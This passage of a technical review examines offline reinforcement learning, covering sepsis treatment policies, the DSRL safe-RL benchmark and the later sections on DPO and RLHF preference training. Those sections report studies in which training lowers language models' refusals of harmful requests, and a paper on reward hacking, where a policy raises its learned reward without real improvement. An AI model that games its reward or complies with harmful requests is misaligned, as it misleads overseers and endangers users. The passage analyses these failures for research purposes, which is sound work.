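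Gottesman and colleagues learned treatment policies from the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and its reward depended on whether the patient survived. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively and many had died, so the recorded treatments had low values. With no data on equally ill patients who went untreated, the algorithm overrated that option, which is extrapolation error. Counting similar untreated patients would have exposed it.

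The problem was hard to detect in the evaluation. Of 3,855 patients in the test set, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatments that the learned policy would have chosen. Even for a policy that always picked the doctors' most common treatment, the figure was 167. A full match is unlikely in a long stay. The average stay involved 13 decisions, and if doctors agree with a policy half the time, the chance that all 13 match is one in 8,192. The 25 matching patients were also untypical, because their stays averaged only 3.7 four-hour intervals.

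One estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all others, including the doctors' policy. That estimate used only patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and they had been less ill from the start. Another estimate, from a learned model of the patients, put the new policy's value at about 70, compared with about 30 for the doctors' policy. On that scale, a value of about 50 would have meant that every patient survived. Comparing an estimate with the best possible value is a quick test that doesn't require finding neighbours or estimating densities.

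A plot of mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses can seem to show that a policy works. The plot is often U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the two doses agree. Gottesman and colleagues found similar curves for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends low doses appears to do well.

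In *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) nevertheless offer such a curve as evidence that their policy is valid. They used a version of BCQ to keep doses close to recorded ones, which should limit extrapolation error. Their policy would have given vasopressors to 14.1 per cent of patients in the first two hours, whereas 10.7 per cent received them. It also tended towards larger doses in two of three drug classes. The curve cannot show whether enough similar patients had received those larger doses for a reliable estimate.

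Sun and Tang report effective sample sizes and handle rare treatments more carefully. To avoid weights of zero, they evaluate a softened policy that follows the recommendation 90 per cent of the time and otherwise copies the clinicians. Each disagreement between the recommendation and the recorded treatment then multiplies a patient's weight by 0.1, so three disagreements reduce it a thousandfold. The softened policy is easier to evaluate, but the data still contain no outcomes for a recommended dose that no clinician gave. They also compare decision intervals of one, two, four and eight hours. An 80-hour record contains 20 decisions at four-hour intervals and 80 at one-hour intervals, so the shorter interval multiplies more ratios together and makes the estimate noisier.

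These studies all used past records, and their policies treated no patients, so they found unsafe recommendations and unreliable evaluation, not harm to patients. Some of the faults also have causes other than sparse or missing data. If the records omit something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, adding more patients makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. In another experiment by Gottesman and colleagues, a policy that controlled only ventilation recommended it too often. The overuse disappeared when the policy could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

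### What the standard benchmark measures

In a simulator, researchers can run the policy and measure its true cost. The standard set of simulated tasks is Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), by Liu and colleagues. It has 38 tasks: 21 in SafetyGym, where robots avoid hazards or obey speed limits; eight running and circling tasks in BulletGym; and nine driving tasks in MetaDrive. The datasets contain more than 75,000 trajectories. Liu and colleagues trained several online algorithms under different cost limits, pooled the resulting trajectories and removed many with similar total reward and cost. The data so produced cover a wide range of safe and unsafe outcomes, unlike a log of careful drivers.

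The benchmark tests each method under three cost limits per task: 10, 20 and 40 per episode in BulletGym and MetaDrive, and 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGym. It then averages the scaled cost over the three limits, three training runs and 20 test episodes per run. This average can hide violations. For example, a policy with costs of 15, 14 and 20 under limits of 10, 20 and 40 scores 0.9 and counts as safe, although it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

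The table counts the non-driving tasks on which each method met the limit by this measure. The last column comes from Chemingui and colleagues, who tested O3SRL, their method for choosing the multiplier, and eight others on the BulletGym tasks under a limit of 5. CDT is a sequence model that predicts the next action from recent history, a target reward and a remaining cost allowance. CCAC trains one policy for many cost limits.

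| Method | Original limits, 29 tasks | Limit of 5, eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying safe trajectories | 23 | 1 |
| CDT | 14 | 2 |
| CPQ | 11 | 5 |
| COptiDICE | 8 | 1 |
| Copying everything | 7 | – |
| BCQ-Lag | 7 | – |
| BEAR-Lag | 5 | 1 |
| CCAC | – | 4 |
| CAPS | – | 6 |
| FISOR | – | 6 |
| O3SRL | – | 8 |

Copying safe trajectories did best among the original baselines but failed to meet the strict limit on seven of eight tasks. O3SRL combines an ordinary offline algorithm with five multipliers between 0 and 5. Every ten training steps, it updates the probability of choosing each multiplier, making larger ones more likely when the estimated cost exceeds the limit. The update relies on a rough value estimate, so underestimating the cost can favour too small a multiplier.

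O3SRL's perfect result is also an average over three training runs. On DroneRun its average cost was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Costs cannot be negative, so these figures are possible only if two runs had a cost of almost zero and the third produced an unsafe policy with a cost of about twice the limit.

Budget-conditioned reachability, the method by which Brahmanage and Kumar rule out actions that exceed the remaining cost budget, also has to update that budget after every step. Subtracting each cost works if the environment is deterministic. In a random environment, bad luck could leave the agent with a budget that no action can meet, so they use the update

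$$\delta'=V_c^*(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_c^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the current budget, $Q_c^*(s,a)$ is the lowest expected cost achievable after the action, and $V_c^*(s')$ is the lowest expected cost achievable from the next state. Suppose the budget is 10 and $Q_c^*$ is 8, which leaves 2 to spare. The action has no immediate cost and leads with equal probability to states where the lowest achievable expected costs are 12 and 4. Ignoring discounting, the new budget is 14 or 6, which averages 10 and leaves 2 to spare in either state. But if the critic estimates $Q_c^*$ as 2 instead of 8, the agent appears to have 8 to spare, and its true expected cost can reach 16.

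The method's average cost stayed within the limit on all 28 tasks in its main results. On the driving tasks it earned an average reward of 0.69, compared with 0.42 for CDT and 0.38 for CAPS. Individual results again varied. On PointButton1 the cost averaged 0.79 times the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some results must have been far above the limit.

Brahmanage and Kumar also tested it on a navigation task based on recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait. It succeeded in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for CAPS. Its rate of close encounters with other ships was 0.26, compared with 0.30 for the recorded experts. CCAC had the lowest rate, 0.11, but never succeeded. Its ships averaged 21.4 metres per second, nearly five times the experts' speed, which a distance check would probably have flagged.

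*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents another method, which met the limit on 35 of the 38 tasks. It trains a sequence model only on safe trajectories and relabels them as if they had started with the full cost allowance. With a limit of 10, a trajectory that cost 3 is relabeled to start with an allowance of 10 and end with 7 left. Su and colleagues do this because few recorded trajectories have costs close to the limit, where a small error can cause a violation.

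### Why the score does not identify the error

Suppose the limit is 10 and a policy's true cost is 14. The critic may have underestimated the cost of an action that no driver took, or of one whose few records happened to show low costs. Or the critic may have estimated the cost correctly, but an unstable multiplier failed to bring it down. The score, which is the true cost divided by the limit, is 1.4 in all three cases. Reporting the estimated cost as well would identify the third case but not distinguish the first two. A policy can also score below 1 despite large errors, if the critic underestimates cost in one region and overestimates it in another.

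The score also depends on the task. Liu and colleagues note that the circling tasks in SafetyGym and BulletGym have almost identical definitions, yet many methods break the limit in SafetyGym and meet it in BulletGym. They attribute this to SafetyGym's longer episodes and shorter simulation steps. CDT and the method of Su and colleagues are sequence models with no bootstrapped cost critic, so when they break a limit, the violation must have another cause, such as poor predictions of actions.

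In a simulator, researchers can trace a critic's error to the steps that cause it. Let $\hat V_c(s)$ be the average of $\hat Q_c(s,a)$ over the policy's actions. The total underestimate of cost is then

$$V_c^\pi-\hat V_c^\pi=\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t e_t\right],\qquad e_t=c_t+\gamma\hat V_c(s_{t+1})-\hat Q_c(s_t,a_t).$$

The quantity $e_t$ is the error that arises at step $t$, excluding errors inherited from later steps. Summing $e_t$ separately over steps with no, few and many nearby records shows how much each group contributes. In the junction example, with reward in place of cost, this would attribute the whole error at A to the untried right turn at D.

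### An experiment that separates the causes

A controlled experiment would create both errors on purpose and measure them in the same task. It could work as follows.

1. Build three similar regions into a simulator, such as three sets of gateways with the same true risks, and collect a large dataset that covers them all.
2. Delete every record from one region, thin the second to a few records per action, and leave the third intact.
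3. Train a cost critic for a fixed policy that uses all three regions. At many state-action pairs in each, reset the simulator, run the policy repeatedly and compare the average true cost with the estimate.
4. Repeat with many random thinnings, and rotate the regions so that no region is always the one without data.
5. Let the learner optimise its own policy and repeat the measurements.

The costs must depend on chance or jump at a threshold, since a single record would determine a fixed cost. If they depend on chance, the errors in the thinned region should vary from one thinning to the next but average close to zero for the fixed policy. When the optimiser can choose, the cost estimate for its choice should be too low, as at the depot's gateways. In the deleted region, the errors should depend mostly on how the critic generalises. Restoring records to the thinned region should shrink its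 errors but leave those in the deleted region largely unchanged.

Liu and colleagues approximate parts of this design with filters that alter their datasets. When they reduced the number of trajectories, most methods became less safe. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were among the most affected, while CDT was fairly stable. They also relabelled up to 10 per cent of the high-cost trajectories as "lucky" ones with low cost and high reward, which imitates the chance outcomes that cause interpolation error. In SafetyGym, CPQ's reward then fell sharply and its cost rose. A third filter removed the more rewarding half of the low-cost trajectories, and the learned policies usually became more dangerous in BulletGym. But the filters select whole trajectories by their total reward and cost, so they cannot remove all the data from one region of states and actions while only reducing it in another.

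*OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether giving more weight to safe and rewarding data could make up for an unbalanced dataset. This worked when the data covered the full range of behaviour, but worked poorly on a "tempting" dataset of rewarding but unsafe trajectories, because the necessary records were absent. *OASIS* instead generates new trajectories with a diffusion model. Comparing the two results helps distinguish unbalanced data from missing data, but doesn't distinguish either from having too few records, since a record with a lucky outcome is still unrepresentative when given more weight.

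None of the experiments discussed here measures the cost error in both a deleted region and a thinned region of the same task. Li and colleagues erased two areas of a maze but measured only the robot's success. Cho and Sun compare true and estimated costs at common and rare state-action pairs in an error map, but only for small random problems.

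## Do the same errors occur when language models are trained on fixed preference data?

Developers often train language models on a fixed set of human judgements. Like any driving log, this set has gaps and thinly covered areas. For each prompt $x$, it contains a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. The prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the language model is the policy. The behaviour policy is whatever wrote the recorded responses, often an earlier version of the same model.

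Most preference data have no cost function or limit. Annotators prefer the safer response, so the closest equivalent of a safety violation occurs when a model complies with harmful requests despite a good training loss. SafeDPO, a method described in *Suan* (2026), also uses a label that marks each response as safe or unsafe.

Extrapolation error occurs when language models are trained on fixed preference data, and one experiment measured a large fall in refusals. Interpolation error very probably occurs too, but there is little direct evidence about it.

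### From comparisons to a policy

The Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of human judgements, assigns each response a hidden reward $r$. Given a prompt $x$, the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. For example, a reward gap of 1.39 means annotators choose the higher-reward response 80 per cent of the time.

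In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model $\hat r$ to the comparisons. They then train the policy, often with an algorithm called PPO, to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the language model before this training. PPO generates new responses as it goes, but a reward model learned from the fixed data scores them and may overrate unfamiliar ones.

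Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. The best policy for the objective above satisfies $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we subtract one response's reward from the other's, which leaves the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

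The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is an implicit reward that acts as a critic, but it is not trained by bootstrapping. Each response is treated as a single action with no next state, so no training target contains the critic's own estimate. The overestimation loop of ordinary offline reinforcement learning therefore cannot arise, though the policy can still come to favour responses that no annotator judged. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that implicit rewards tend to generalise worse than a separate reward model, especially on unfamiliar data.

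### Responses that nobody compared

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two recorded responses. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.009 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.1 and 0.001. The second policy assigns the remaining 0.899 probability to responses that nobody compared.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example with three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss. The RLHF objective rules this policy out, because its penalty is infinite for any policy that can produce a response the reference model never does.

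Unlike the model in the example, real language models give every response some probability. The example also assumes that annotators never disagree. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption about annotators and still finds that DPO can fail. The paper proves that DPO needs *global coverage*, which means that for every policy, the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ must stay below some constant. If the reference model gives each token (a word or part of a word) of a 100-token response a probability of 0.1, the constant must be at least $10^{100}$ to cover a policy that always gives that response. RLHF needs coverage only of policies near the reference model, because it measures the penalty on newly generated responses.

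Xu and colleagues also trained the 2023 model Llama-2-7B on a dataset of safety judgements. A separate evaluation model classified 41.6 per cent of Llama's responses as safe before preference training, 55.4 per cent after DPO and 99.5 per cent after PPO. When they fine-tuned Llama on safe responses from the dataset before DPO, the figure after DPO rose to 71.8 per cent. They attribute the gain to a smaller mismatch between the model and the data, but the fine-tuning on safe responses could have raised the figure by itself.

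### When training to refuse reduces refusals

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied a related failure that they call *likelihood displacement*, in which the training loss falls but so does the average log probability of the preferred responses. In one test of small models, they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose.

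A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model places words on a scale from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal representation of the prompt in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is $-1-(-2)=1$, towards agreement. If the words keep their positions, a step of size 1 adds each word's position to its score. "No" gains 1 point on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" also gains 2 points on "No".

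Training a model to prefer refusals can also make it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe prompts, generated two responses to each prompt, and trained the models with DPO to prefer refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on test prompts. For more than 70 per cent of prompts, both responses were refusals, so the data for those prompts contained no comparison between refusing and complying. The fall in refusals is therefore a new form of extrapolation error.

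Displacement can also be harmless or even useful. If both recorded responses are mediocre, a good policy should give them less probability. Song and colleagues show that DPO can then move probability to a better response that is missing from the data, if the model generalises correctly. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives less reason to expect this, because the loss contains no explicit signal to raise the probability of good responses that are absent from the comparisons.

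### What later work has changed

The 2024 experiments on safety and refusals used models with at most 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current ones. Later work has confirmed displacement and explained more of it, but none of the studies discussed here repeats the refusal experiment on a current frontier model.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that DPO gradually lowered the combined probability of the two recorded responses, and attributes this to both the loss itself and the use of offline data. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that when other models wrote the responses, probability moved to the response that was already most likely under the model, while preferred and unseen responses both lost probability. The result may therefore be safe or dangerous, depending on whether that most likely response is a refusal or a harmful answer.

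Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, explain why the penalty in RLHF does not prevent recorded responses from losing probability. They prove that the DPO loss would be the same if the penalty covered only recorded responses. In that version of the problem, if some unrecorded response has a learned reward at least as high as the recorded ones, the best policy gives each recorded response at most 37 per cent of its original probability. This result describes the optimum, not the course of training, but their measurements fit it. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes through the data, 99.63 per cent of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three.

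The cause of displacement is still unsettled. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to an implicit reward that does not fully account for unseen responses. *Suan* attributes it to the form of the gradient, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links it to pairs whose preference signal is weak or ambiguous. These explanations are compatible, since two similar refusals give a weak signal and the loss does little to control which responses gain probability.

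### Few comparisons on rare harmful prompts

Suppose annotators prefer a refusal to a harmful answer 80 per cent of the time, and the data contain three comparisons for a rare kind of request. The chance that at least two of the three favour the harmful answer is 10 per cent. With 31 comparisons, the chance of a wrong majority is less than one in 10,000. A wrong majority is interpolation error, because more comparisons of the same kind would correct it.

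Even when the majority is correct, the estimated reward gap can be the wrong size. If all three annotators agree, the gap that best fits their choices is infinite, while the true gap is 1.39. DPO has the same problem, because its loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Identity preference optimisation, a variant of DPO, limits how large the gap grows. This reduces overconfidence, but neither this method nor an ensemble of reward models all trained on the same three judgements corrects a wrong majority.

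There is little direct evidence that they do. None of the experiments discussed here varies the number of comparisons for one kind of harmful request and measures the reward error on those requests. In the closest test, Xu and colleagues removed pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and DPO's safety rate rose from 71.8 to 80.8 per cent. That test is more about uninformative comparisons than scarce ones.

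*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical result for methods that learn only from comparisons of the initial model's responses. In the worst case, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to a coverage coefficient, which is large when the initial model rarely produces the responses that matter.

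### Stronger penalties and the chi-squared divergence

The simplest remedy is to raise $\beta$, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the Kullback–Leibler penalty is poorly suited to this because, if rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the best policy under it can multiply a response's probability by about $e^{R/\beta}$. They add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's own responses and reduces the largest factor to roughly $1+R/\beta$. Their method, χPO, implements this by replacing $\log z$ with $z+\log z$ in the DPO loss, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

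Suppose that the reference model gives a harmful response one time in 10,000, and that the learned reward is wrongly 1 for this response and 0 for all others. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under the Kullback–Leibler penalty gives the harmful response 69 per cent of the time, compared with 0.09 per cent under the combined penalty. Raising $\beta$ to 0.46 lowers the Kullback–Leibler figure to 0.09 per cent too, but it also weakens the effect of correct rewards. If a good response starts at 10 per cent and correctly has a reward of 1, the best policy gives it 49 per cent of the time under the Kullback–Leibler penalty with $\beta=0.46$, and 72 per cent under the combined penalty with $\beta=0.1$.

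The chi-squared penalty depends on how common a response is, not on how many annotators judged it. If the reference model gives a harmful answer 20 per cent of the time and a few unlucky comparisons give that answer a reward of 1, the combined penalty with $\beta=0.1$ lets its frequency rise to 98 per cent. The penalty protects mainly against rare and unrecorded responses, much as CQL does.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO competes with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data don't cover all other policies. They tested χPO on summaries of online posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and $\beta=0.05$. Pipano and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same task with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added their own method, SquaredPO, which removes the built-in pressure to lower the probability of recorded responses. The table gives the percentage of summaries that an AI judge preferred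 to a baseline. Figures are comparable only within each study because the two studies used different baselines.

| Epochs | DPO (Huang) | χPO (Huang) | DPO (Pipano) | χPO (Pipano) | SquaredPO (Pipano) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

The methods perform about equally well after one epoch, but the newer ones do better with longer training. Neither study measured refusals or harmful answers.

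Choosing better pairs may help as much as changing the penalty. Razin and colleagues scored how similar the two responses in each pair were in the model's internal representation, then trained on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar responses. The refusal rate rose instead of falling. Adding a loss term for imitating the preferred responses also raised it, but by less.

### Fresh data from the current model

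Annotators can also judge new responses during training and correct overrated ones, as trial and error does in online learning. Kim, Yun and colleagues prove that DPO can converge much faster this way, because each update improves the coverage of the next batch. Their theorem assumes a simplified policy, a correct model of the annotators and a first batch large enough to be informative. They also warn that repeated training on one AI annotator's judgements can lead to overfitting.

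In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, a learned reward model labelled fresh responses in each round. DPO's safety rate reached 86.7 per cent after one round and 99.9 per cent after four, level with PPO's, but its responses were much less helpful than PPO's. Fresh data did not improve DPO's results on programming problems, where test cases gave almost perfect feedback. On introductory problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6 per cent before preference training, 34.2 per cent after repeated DPO and 44.4 per cent after PPO.

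New responses do not help if they are too alike. The models in the refusal experiment had written their own training pairs, but most of those pairs still contained two refusals. HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, uses new responses without anyone having to judge them. It trains on the recorded comparisons and measures the Kullback–Leibler penalty on responses from the current model. This restores the control over unrecorded responses that DPO lacks, and HyPO outperformed DPO on summaries and general chat.

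### Can offline caution backfire later?

Developers may train a cautious policy offline and then continue training it online against a learned reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that greater caution in the first stage can increase *reward hacking* in the second, where a policy raises its learned reward without improving its real performance.

They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on general preference data at three values of $\beta$. They then trained each version online on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three Qwen3-1.7B reward models as the learned reward. They measured true performance by the share of correct answers. To measure hacking damage, they divided the learned reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the second ratio from the first, and added up the positive differences over training.

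| $\beta$ in DPO | Hacking damage | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues' measurements give little support to the explanation they propose, that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's responses less varied and concentrates them where the reward models are unreliable. The entropy of the policies, a measure of variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings. The responses of the most cautious policy were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data. They state that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but the proof in their appendix shows the opposite.

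The damage measure is doubtful too. It ignores negative values, but the difference between learned reward and accuracy was negative for most of the training. At the lowest $\beta$ the difference fell to about −3 million, which suggests that it was divided by a starting value close to zero. Three values in random order would also be increasing one time in six.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of offline caution. The online penalty depends on $\beta$ too, so the three versions differed in their later training as well as their starting points. A fairer test would give every version the same online penalty, repeat each run several times and include harmful requests, since accuracy in mathematics is weak evidence of safety.
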